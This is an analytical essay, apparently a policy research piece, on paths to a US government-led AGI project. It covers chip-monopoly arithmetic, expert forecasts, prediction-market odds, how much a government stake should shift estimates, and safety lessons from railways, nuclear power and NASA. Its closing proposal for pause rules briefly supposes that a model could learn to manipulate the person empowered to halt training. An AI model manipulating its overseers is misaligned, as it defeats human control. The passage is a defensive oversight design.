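| Civilian demand | Almost none | Most of the market |
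| Tracking | A few plants, with material that inspectors can weigh | About 20 million chips, which owners can resell or rent out remotely |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years at the frontier |
| Share needed for a monopoly | Nearly everything above laboratory quantities | Perhaps 90 percent or more |

The US government could tighten export rules or take over chip factories on American soil and still not control TSMC's factories in Taiwan. This makes the supply of new chips harder to control than TSMC's position suggests.

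Big clusters of chips are easier to track than single chips, since a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and takes years to build. After a sale, though, someone can carry a chip across a border in a suitcase, or use it remotely by renting it over the internet. AI chips also have ordinary uses, such as detecting bank fraud, so finding a thousand of them doesn't by itself prove a crime, as finding unlicensed plutonium does.

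To prevent anyone else from doing a competitive training run, the government would have to own more than 1 − T/S of the world's chips, where S is the total number of chips and T is the number the run needs. This assumes that everyone outside the government could pool their chips. With 20 million chips in the world and a run that needs 200,000, the government would need more than 99 percent. If the run needed 2 million, the threshold would fall to 90 percent. Better algorithms would raise the threshold by reducing the number of chips a run needs. If they halved the smaller run to 100,000 chips, it would rise to 99.5 percent.

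This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because thousands of small owners would struggle to combine their chips into one training run. The government could leave small owners alone and take chips only from owners with enough to train a frontier model by themselves. But five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a government that wanted a monopoly would probably have to take chips from all of them. It would also have to compensate them and find another way to serve their customers.

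A government could instead buy every new chip and wait for the old ones to become a small share of the world's computing power. Suppose the total doubles every year and the government gets all of the increase. Starting from nothing, it would own 50 percent after one year, 75 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three. Even if every chipmaker cooperated, it would take almost seven years to reach 99 percent, and private developers could train many generations of models in that time.

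However, a national AGI project could be first without a monopoly. The government would need only a larger or better-run cluster than its strongest competitor, and it could rent one. A monopoly would be useful mainly for stopping everyone else, and requiring licences for large training runs would be a much cheaper way to do that than owning the chips. This would resemble the nuclear system after 1964, when companies owned their fuel but the government could still refuse to let them have it.

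## What do forecasters expect, and how far should a stake move the estimate?

The most careful forecast so far puts the chance of a government-led project at about one in three. It comes from a 2025 workshop held by IAPS, the think tank that created the two-part test for such a project. The workshop took place before the US government bought a stake in Intel, and none of the many reasons participants gave for their answers concerned government shareholding. Their figure is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show how much a stake would change that chance.

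### How eleven people arrived at 34 percent

IAPS listed 82 possible participants, invited 26 and recruited 11, according to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

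The main question asked forecasters to assume that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it. An AIR-10 system is one that speeds up algorithm research tenfold. In principle, researchers could test for this by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and other teams one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had used the system would then compare the results.

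The workshop used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which lets people learn from each other's arguments without making them agree. It took three hours:

1. After some training in forecasting, each participant gave a probability and reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants read each other's answers under pseudonyms and could change their own.
3. IAPS showed them data on who had led 35 past American innovations.
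4. They discussed their disagreements and gave final answers, which IAPS averaged.

On average, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11 to 61 percent.

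IAPS also asked what form the project would take.

| Form of project | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government can use everyone's talent without picking a winner | Competitors may work badly together |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build AIR-10 and would welcome the money | The government would have to pick a winner |
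| Government lab | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Its labs are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Officials may not notice a project's importance until it ends |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military adversary might get far ahead | Companies are already trying to build it |

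The 4 percent estimate for nationalization covers only takeovers in the middle of a project. If the government took over two developers and merged them, IAPS would count that as a consortium. A takeover after AIR-10 existed wouldn't count at all, although three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once someone had built it. The chance of nationalization in the ordinary sense could therefore be well above 4 percent.

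The 34 percent is also conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the United States by 2035. If there is a 70 percent chance of that, the chance of a government-led AIR-10 project by 2035 is 0.7 × 34 percent, or about 24 percent.

Participants thought that if there was a government-led project, the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it was 46 percent.

The discussion changed few minds. Participants' first answers explain about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. But the two who ended up most sceptical became less certain. One widened their range from 2–16 percent to 0–35 percent, and the other from 0–25 percent to 1–40 percent.

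Events since the workshop affect some of the reasons. Three participants said the political climate didn't support nationalization. Since then, a Republican president has praised public stakes in AI developers, a senator has proposed taking half their stock, and a defence secretary has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against one of them. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organize a project. AI research has since become more automated, which leaves officials less time. But the Commerce Department blocked Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, so the government can move quickly when it uses a power it already has. Some of these changes make nationalization more likely and others make it less likely, and they don't justify moving far from 34 percent.

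### How often has the government led before?

The 35 innovations in the IAPS data fall into five overlapping groups. A government-led project produced:

- 78 percent of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1 percent of American GDP;
- 63 percent of ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build;
- 57 percent of technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- 40 percent of general-purpose technologies, such as the computer;
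- 23 percent of historically important AI models.

AIR-10 arguably belongs to all five groups, so the prediction depends on how much weight each one gets. IAPS gave participants a tool that estimates how much each feature affects the chance of government leadership and combines the results. With equal weights, it predicts a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, with a range of 21 to 88 percent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the historical data, but their final average was still 25 points below the tool's. Staying below the tool's estimate seems sensible, because the most recent group, AI models, has the lowest rate of government leadership, and one participant pointed out that government-led technology projects have been rarer since the Cold War.

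In a different count, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023, which gives a lower base rate of 28 percent. The numbers are fractional because several parties developed some of the technologies together. Control here means making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The rate was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 percent in other years. It was 38 percent for projects whose cost, as a share of GDP, would equal more than a billion dollars today, and 24 percent for the rest.

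The rate is probably lower in large part because the 27.5 innovations include some made abroad, such as the automobile, which the US government had little chance to lead. IAPS left these out, which fits the question better because the question is about AI developed in the United States. The two counts also share many cases, so they aren't independent evidence.

The difference between the wartime and peacetime rates of government control depends on very few cases. The government controlled the equivalent of 2.33 of the 12 peacetime innovations, or 19 percent, and one more would have raised that to 28 percent. The wartime years also all fall between 1914 and 1991, so anything else unusual about that period could explain their higher rate. It's still plausible that a cold war with China would make a government-led project more likely, but we can't estimate from these numbers by how much.

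### Betting on stakes and betting on control

Prediction platforms cover two different events, the government taking shares in an AI developer and the government taking control of one. Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities, has two questions on control: *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (the rest of the question concerns a nationalized organization) and *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). On Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40 percent. Octagon AI tracks a Kalshi contract on control, and Accrue's *which companies will the us take a stake in* lists prices for Polymarket contracts on stakes.

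| Event | Platform and date | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | | |
| A nationalized organization develops the first AGI | Metaculus, December 2024 | 12% | 69 forecasters |
| The government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| The government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi, spring 2026 | 40% | 419 contracts traded |
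| **Stake** | | | |
| The government takes a stake in OpenAI before 2027 | Polymarket, July 2026 | 16% | About $1,000 traded |
| The government takes a stake in Anthropic before 2027 | Polymarket, July 2026 | 20% | About $1,000 traded |

None of these questions matches the IAPS test. The Kalshi contract covers any private AI company, however small, and doesn't require the government to get a finished model. If a regulator took over a bankrupt start-up that made medical software, traders who had bet on control would have a good case for being paid. But if the Energy Department directed a training run under a voluntary contract and received the weights, that would be a government-led project, yet it might not count as taking control of a company.

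The Kalshi price also has very little money behind it, since the holders of 419 contracts can receive at most $419 in total. PredictMarketCap (2026) gave the price as 37 percent on 18 March. According to Octagon AI, it fell from 43 to 34 percent on 16 April and was back at 43 percent two days later, with no news to explain either move. The Metaculus estimate of 20 percent draws on more people, but it predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

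Prediction-market prices on government stakes have been even less reliable. On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) reported that, around the same time, the price on a government stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 percent in three days. The article warned that the jump rested mostly on statements, and that a deal would probably need approval from Congress and perhaps the consent of OpenAI's investors.

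By July the price for OpenAI had fallen to 16 percent, below the price for Anthropic. That makes little sense given the news at the time. On 2 July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government shares. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. Only about a thousand dollars had been traded, so one careless trader could have produced the gap.

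The government still owned no shares in any AI developer in November, and the contracts expire on 31 December. Unless it makes a deal by then, the traders who paid 64 cents in June will lose their money. Political enthusiasm for public ownership was a poor guide to whether the government would buy shares within seven months, and is presumably a worse guide to whether officials will run an AGI project years from now.

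### Two predictions with dates

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario called *AI 2027*. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* summarizes it as predicting that by 2027 the government will partner closely with the leading American developer and control key decisions about training and deployment.

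Both predictions still have time to come true. So far, *AI 2027* looks more accurate about deployment than about training. In June 2026 the government decided for 18 days whether the public could use a leading model, and it has a voluntary process for testing models before release. But it doesn't decide when training runs start, and the White House accord leaves the companies and their auditors to monitor training.

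The government also hasn't chosen a single partner. It signed the same accord with six companies, including Anthropic, which it was fighting in court. This fits the view of the four IAPS participants who thought the government wouldn't want to pick a winner. If one developer pulled far ahead, officials might no longer see partnering with it as picking a winner.

Aschenbrenner's prediction covers roughly the same period as the Metaculus question about control before 2029, which stood at 20 percent. The two aren't directly comparable, because a project run by contract might fulfil Aschenbrenner's prediction without counting as control on Metaculus, but most forecasters there were clearly more sceptical. If 2028 ends without a government project, that will be only weak evidence against a later one. Aschenbrenner expected the government to act because AGI would be close, so if AGI is late, the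 project may be too.

Either prediction could come true without the government buying a share in anything.

### Why past takeovers don't give a rate

A more direct way to estimate the effect of a stake would be to count how often takeovers have followed stakes in the past. The table sorts the main cases from railways, oil, aircraft, finance and technology by what the state owned beforehand.

| What the state owned beforehand | It later took a majority or operating control | It went no further |
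|---|---|---|
| A minority of the company's shares | Aramco; GMAC | Citigroup; Bank of America; ByteDance's main Chinese unit; Intel, so far |
| Other companies in the industry or its supply chain | Prussian railways, from 1879; French railways, 1937 | DeepSeek, so far |
| A majority from an early stage | | Anglo-Persian; Equinor |
| Nothing significant | US railways, 1917; Mexican oil, 1938; Iranian oil, 1951; French aircraft makers, 1936–37; US steel mills, 1952; Rolls-Royce, 1971; Conrail, 1976; British Aerospace, 1977; Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008; AIG, 2008; General Motors, 2009 | Lockheed, 1971; Chrysler, 1980 |

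Taken at face value, the table suggests that a minority stake protects a company from takeover. The state took over in two of the six cases where it held a minority stake, and in eleven of the thirteen where it had no significant stake.

This is almost certainly an illusion. The bottom row contains companies and industries that people write about because the state took them over or rescued them. It leaves out the many thousands of companies in which a government held no stake and never intervened. Including them would bring the bottom row's takeover rate close to zero.

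The top row has the same problem. More than 700 institutions took part in the Treasury's bank programme at its peak, but the table includes only two of them. Historians have little reason to write about a government that bought preferred shares in a regional bank and sold them three years later. Adding a separate entry for each of the other institutions would lower the takeover rate for minority stakes to a few percent at most.

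Even current stakes are hard to count, because no federal agency publishes an official list (Ehsan 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Later histories will record the stakes that lead to takeovers but may omit those that the government quietly sells.

Aramco shows another problem with the counting. Saudi Arabia bought its first 25 percent under an agreement that already scheduled a majority stake, so the first purchase can hardly count as an independent cause of the later takeover.

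Researchers could avoid much of this by listing stakes before anyone knows how they turn out. The Cato Institute dashboard comes close, since it records every announced American deal and its terms. Suppose researchers followed all 40 companies in the October count for five years and the government took over none of them. If the cases were independent, a five-year takeover rate above about 7 percent would be unlikely, because at that rate the chance of seeing no takeovers would be only about 5 percent. But the cases aren't independent, since the same president and few officials made all the deals. The 40 companies also include no leading AI developer.

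### How stakes can predict projects without causing them

Better counts would not rule out common causes, such as alarm about China that leads a government both to buy shares and to start an AGI project.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that officials come to see AI as vital to national security. If they do, there is a 60 percent chance that they buy stakes in AI companies and a 50 percent chance that they start a government-led project. If they don't, the chances are 20 percent and 10 percent. Assume also that, whichever view officials take, buying a stake doesn't change the chance that they start a project.

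Now imagine 1,000 governments that behave this way.

| | Governments | Of these, with a government-led project |
|---|---|---|
| AI vital, stake | 300 | 150 |
| AI vital, no stake | 200 | 100 |
| AI not vital, stake | 100 | 10 |
| AI not vital, no stake | 400 | 40 |

Of the 400 governments with stakes, 160 (40 percent) have a project, compared with 140 of the 600 without stakes (23 percent). The 400 governments would have started just as many projects if they had never bought their shares, but an observer who saw only the stakes and the projects might conclude that stakes make a project much more likely.

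The gap arises because three quarters of governments with stakes see AI as vital, compared with a third of those without. The rate is 50 percent among governments that see AI as vital and 10 percent among those that don't, whether or not they hold a stake.

Suppose instead that stakes have a small effect. In the second row of the next table, a stake raises the chance of a project by 5 percentage points, whatever officials think about AI. In the third row, it lowers the chance by 5 points, perhaps because the shares satisfy some of the people who want public control.

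| True effect of a stake | Projects among governments with stakes | Projects among governments without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
| Raises the chance by 5 points | 45% | 23% | 22 points |
| Lowers the chance by 5 points | 35% | 23% | 12 points |

In all three rows, projects are more common among governments with stakes, even in the row where stakes prevent some projects. The gap would disappear only if stakes lowered the chance of a project by about 17 points on average. So even if takeovers had clearly tended to follow stakes in the past, that wouldn't settle whether buying shares helps cause takeovers.

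The same numbers show why a forecaster should react to a stake differently from an official who is deciding whether to buy one. In the first version of the example, the chance of a project is 30 percent before anyone knows whether the government will buy shares. News of a purchase should raise the forecaster's estimate to 40 percent, even though the official should expect the decision to have no effect on the chance of a project.

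A forecaster who already knows that officials are worried learns less from the news. If the forecaster is 90 percent sure that officials see AI as vital, the estimate rises only from 46 to 49 percent when the government buys a stake. Most people who follow Washington's AI policy are probably in this position. They can read the executive orders and court filings, so they learn little more about what officials think from a share purchase.

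A stake is also weaker evidence that officials see AI as vital if the government is buying shares in many industries. The administration has bought into minerals, nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as chips, which suggests it likes owning shares in strategic companies generally. In the example, suppose the probability of a stake were 0.5 instead of 0.2 when officials don't see AI as vital. A purchase would then raise the estimate only from 30 percent to 32 percent. The Intel stake probably justifies an increase closer to this one than to the jump to 40 percent.

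### What should change the estimate?

A forecaster can turn this into a rule by asking how many times more likely an observation is if a government-led project is coming than if it isn't. This is the likelihood ratio. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate. For other ratios, the forecaster converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. For example, a probability of 34 percent is odds of 0.34 / 0.66, or about 0.52. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds to about 1.03, which is a probability of 51 percent.

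The ratios in this table are rough judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Observation | Ratio | Estimate, starting from 34% |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes a passive stake in another chipmaker | 1.05 | 35% |
| It takes 5 percent of every leading AI developer, without votes | 1.2 | 38% |
| It votes its shares against a company's board on a business decision | 1.5 | 44% |
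| It gets voting shares and board seats at a leading developer | 2 | 51% |
| It gets formal authority to stop a leading developer's training runs | 3 | 61% |
| It sells its Intel shares | 0.95 | 33% |
| Congress bars federal funds from voting shares in AI companies | 0.9 | 32% |
| A developer refuses to give the government shares and suffers no penalty | 0.8 | 29% |

A passive stake in a chipmaker gets a likelihood ratio close to 1 because the government has bought so many stakes, and because its Intel shares give it almost no say over AI training. Taking five percent of every AI developer would be stronger evidence of a coming nationalized project, since it would show that the administration can get the whole industry to agree to something. But some of the support for that plan comes from people who want dividends, which the government can pay out without interfering in AI training.

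If officials used one of the exceptions in Intel's agreement to vote against the board on an ordinary business decision, they would be reading the contract broadly, and other companies could no longer rely on similar promises. If the Commerce Department rewrote the voting clause after a change in the law, that would also suggest such promises are unreliable.

Authority over training runs gets the highest ratio because it meets the first half of the IAPS test. Officials could get that authority without owning shares, through a contract, a licence or an emergency order. Other signs of a coming project would also have little to do with ownership. The government might move a developer's weights to a federal site, require security clearances for most of its researchers, or hire people who can judge a training run. Money in the federal budget for such a project would be stronger evidence than any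 of these.

Multiplying all these ratios together would overcount the evidence when the events share a cause. If one scare about a Chinese model led the government to buy shares, demand board seats and tighten security within a month, the three events would mostly be evidence of the same alarm, and counting each at its full value would make the estimate much too high.

The table also shows how to predict a project, not what would cause one. The best way to isolate the effect of the shares would be to compare developers that face the same government at the same time. Suppose OpenAI gives the government a 5 percent stake and Anthropic gives nothing. Both would face the same president, laws and fear of China. If officials later took more control over OpenAI's training than over Anthropic's, using votes or information they had as shareholders, the stake would be a likely cause. It probably wouldn't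 be if they used contracts and export controls on both companies.

This comparison would also be imperfect, because the developer that agrees to give the government shares may also be the one most willing to work with it, and might have accepted more control without the stake. Internal records would help show whether the stake or that willingness led to the control. In the Intel lawsuit, the company's notes and minutes suggest that officials used power they already had to get the shares. Similar records from an AI developer could show whether officials later cited their shares when they asked for a say in training.

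## What would each path mean for safety practice?

In October 2000 a train came off the track at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. A rail had broken that managers had known for months was faulty. They were reluctant to close the line and replace it, because Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's tracks, would have had to compensate train operators for the disruption, according to The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?*

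Safety culture means what staff do when caution takes extra time or money. A researcher at an AI developer might get an alarming test result the week before a release, and managers would have to decide whether to delay it. Railtrack's managers had a commercial reason to avoid delays. A government owner might care less about profit, but officials have deadlines and budgets too. Nobody has yet run a government-led AGI project, so the closest evidence comes from power plants, water utilities, railways and spacecraft.

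### Regulating a company you own

According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would want to go easy on safety regulation and then rescue the company in a crisis. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* applied this concern to model releases. In July 2026, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models while the company was discussing a 5 percent government stake.

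If the government held a 5 percent stake, this incentive would be weak, since it would bear only that share of the owners' losses from a delayed release. Officials who like to advertise the profits on their deals might still care about losses of that size. With a majority stake, the government would bear more than half of the losses.

A government can also be lenient toward AI developers without owning shares in them. In a letter of 8 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren complained that the new executive order on AI left developers free to ignore its model reviews. The government held no shares in a leading developer at the time, so ownership can't explain that leniency.

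The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest without owning shares in the companies that built reactors. A 1954 law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s, critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History*. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The following January the NRC took over safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over energy research and development.

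The split removed the conflict of interest, but it didn't immediately make the regulator effective. In March 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. It was only after this that the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training and on small equipment failures that can grow into severe accidents.

The Commerce Department could soon be in the Atomic Energy Commission's position. It manages most of the government's stakes, and it also blocked Claude Fable 5 under export law. If it acquired shares in Anthropic, the same secretary would be responsible for their value and for deciding whether to suspend the company's models. Norway moved its Equinor shares out of the oil ministry to avoid this sort of problem, and Washington could likewise give any AI shares to an office with no regulatory duties.

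### Do public owners follow the rules?

Separate offices help less when the government owns the whole organization. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that regulators have less power over public agencies than over companies. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to win political support for higher charges. A regulator that fines a city's water utility takes money from the people it's supposed to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency can't put the US Navy out of business. Public agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption from Congress.

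To test the argument, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same laws. They looked at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and at 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Their statistical models accounted for size, past violations, local incomes, and differences between states and years.

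| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: failures to test or report | 29% more | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals in violation: any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
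| Power plants and hospitals in violation: a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water utilities in violation: formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase is only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included other kinds of facility, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky cautioned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that the results don't make a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability.

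Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which struggle to raise money. A national AGI project with the president's support would probably have plenty of money, so it would have less reason to save on compliance. But a regulator would find it much harder to punish than a city's water utility, because few agencies would dare to shut down a project that the president considered vital to national security.

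Private owners sometimes have financial reasons to be careful. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at reactors the utilities kept, which removes any trend that affected both groups. The sold reactors had fewer fires and unplanned power changes, and their workers received less radiation, even though the plants produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners managed their plants better because every shutdown cost them sales.

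This finding is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. I think the safest reading is that competition didn't noticeably harm safety and may have improved it.

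Even the favourable reading depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman argues that without one, an owner has too little incentive to operate safely, because the law limits what the owner would have to pay after a catastrophe. An AI developer may have even less incentive. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, but a developer can keep selling a model that sometimes misbehaves unless customers leave or the government blocks it.

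Britain's railways offer a more direct comparison of public and private ownership. The government began privatizing British Rail in April 1994 and divided it into about 100 organizations. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) extended the improving accident trend from 1967–1993 to 2003 and compared it with what happened. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports that the private railway had 9 fatal train accidents, such as collisions and derailments, against 10.8 expected. That difference could easily be chance. There were also 209 fatal accidents to individuals, such as workers struck by trains, against 319 expected, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Japan had 331 train accidents in the twenty years after it privatized its railway, against 452 expected.

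Other writers say privatization made Britain's railways more dangerous. Access Magazine counts eight deaths from 1990 to 1997 and 38 in the first three years under private management. But 31 of those 38 people died in one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans' method is less sensitive to a single severe accident, although it assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at the same rate. Evans concludes only that privatization didn't make the railway less safe.

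Little other research addresses this question. Evans describes a review of privatization and health in developed countries that found only 11 usable studies among 13,359 titles. None of this evidence suggests that ownership alone has a large effect on safety. The Hatfield managers had a bad incentive, but the private railway as a whole had fewer accidents than would be expected from its predecessor's record.

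### Schedule pressure at NASA

NASA, the American space agency, is a better guide than a water utility to how a prestigious national project behaves. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The joint had behaved unexpectedly on earlier flights, but managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had come to treat this as an acceptable risk.

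NASA planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990, although even nine in 1985 had strained its resources, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The Commission also found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference that NASA and Thiokol staff held the day before the launch. NASA required Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

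NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint. It also created a safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff at each spaceflight centre still reported to that centre's director. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more people. Foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

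The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA kept an ambitious schedule for building the International Space Station. Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. In practice, safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, according to the board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes*.

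NASA's own promises and the lack of an alternative to the shuttle put it under pressure to fly, even though it had no shareholders and by 2003 was no longer racing the Soviet Union. The Rogers Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher for a "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Merging every American AI developer into one government project would create the same dependence. If the project paused, the armed forces and millions of customers would have no other domestic source of better models.

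The two inquiries explain accidents at one agency, NASA, and don't compare it with a private operator, so they can't show that state projects are more dangerous. They do show that an agency can be under pressure to hurry even without a profit motive. NASA did pause for 32 months, though only after seven people had died. It's hard to imagine a start-up with monthly loan payments pausing for that long.

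### How the paths differ

With a **standing stake**, private managers still decide how careful to be, so any harm to safety would come mainly through weaker regulation. That risk is modest with a 5 percent stake, and it doesn't arise at Intel because nobody is proposing to keep Intel's products off the market as too dangerous. In a **stepwise buyout**, a government that owns 40 percent of a developer bears much of the cost of its own rules. Once it owns the whole company, the regulator has to discipline another public body.

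An **emergency takeover** would be harder on day-to-day safety work, because staff would get new managers, new reporting lines and probably a deadline all at once. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines and railroads and British nuclear power after deregulation. The researchers found no widespread safety lapses, but warned that rapid change can cause problems, especially during the transition. Those industries were moving away from government control, but a rushed move towards it would cause much of the same disruption.

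A takeover could also make safety problems harder to report. Officials could classify test results, and the outside auditors that developers have promised to hire would then need security clearances to see them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. One advantage of secrecy is that it could help prevent foreign states from stealing a model's weights. Companies may be unable to stop determined spies without government help, and once the weights are stolen, the original developer's safeguards no longer matter.

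In a **rescue**, the worst period for safety may come before the government arrives. American railroads that ran short of money in the 1960s stopped investing in their tracks, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply, according to research that Evans summarizes. Safety improved after deregulation, partly because the railroads had more money and partly because their safety regulator had stronger powers. Hausman warns that the owner of a reactor close to shutting down might skip repairs. An AI developer running out of cash could save money quickly by cutting back on model testing, which brings in no revenue.

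The government could reverse those cuts with new funding, or it could prolong them. The 2009 administration wanted to sell General Motors as soon as practical. A government that wanted to sell an AI developer as quickly would have little reason to pay for safety research that didn't raise the sale price. If it kept the developer, Congress could gradually cut the budget, as happened to the space shuttle.

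An **input monopoly** offers the best chance of slowing AI development, because the government could withhold chips until a developer showed that its next training run was safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a version that wouldn't require the government to own the chips. Only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run, and they might eventually need regulators' approval before each run.

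Some evidence links slower approval to safer operation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American nuclear licensing, finds that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after accounting for many other differences. This might be because reviewers found faults, or because the owners of contested reactors knew that people were watching them. Neither explanation means that a government with a monopoly would necessarily go slowly. For example, critics accused the Atomic Energy Commission of lax regulation while it controlled reactor fuel.

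### Safety rules for a single project

If the government did centralize AGI development, it could write safety rules into the project from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features:

- reports to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones;
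- rules for pausing, with thresholds fixed in advance;
- a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress gives the power to approve or block major steps;
- internal auditors, and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe independently of the people managing it;
- a group that follows other countries' progress and prepares for crises such as the theft of a model;
- research into ways of verifying an international agreement to limit AI;
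- limits on how much of the project's research AI systems may do, and with what authority.

Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff, even a junior one, could halt a training run by going to one designated person. The project would keep that person away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate stop.

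The project would need the board's permission to continue at several points: before training, after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board, such as two thirds, would have to agree. The burden of proof would fall on those who want to proceed, as it should have at NASA before the 1986 Challenger launch.

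NASA also believed that any employee could stop work, but its later experience shows the weakness of such rules. Staff won't trust that power until they see a colleague use it without career damage, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants dissenters to be able to stay anonymous and argue through a representative. A spy or a disgruntled employee could also misuse the power to delay the project, but a pause that needs senior approval after an hour or so wouldn't delay it much.

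A more serious difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models far more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules would therefore probably have to pause. The president, who had created the project to beat China to AGI, would then be under great pressure to overrule the board, though legal authority from Congress would make overruling it harder. A president could also misuse the finished model, and these safety checks would only partly address that danger.

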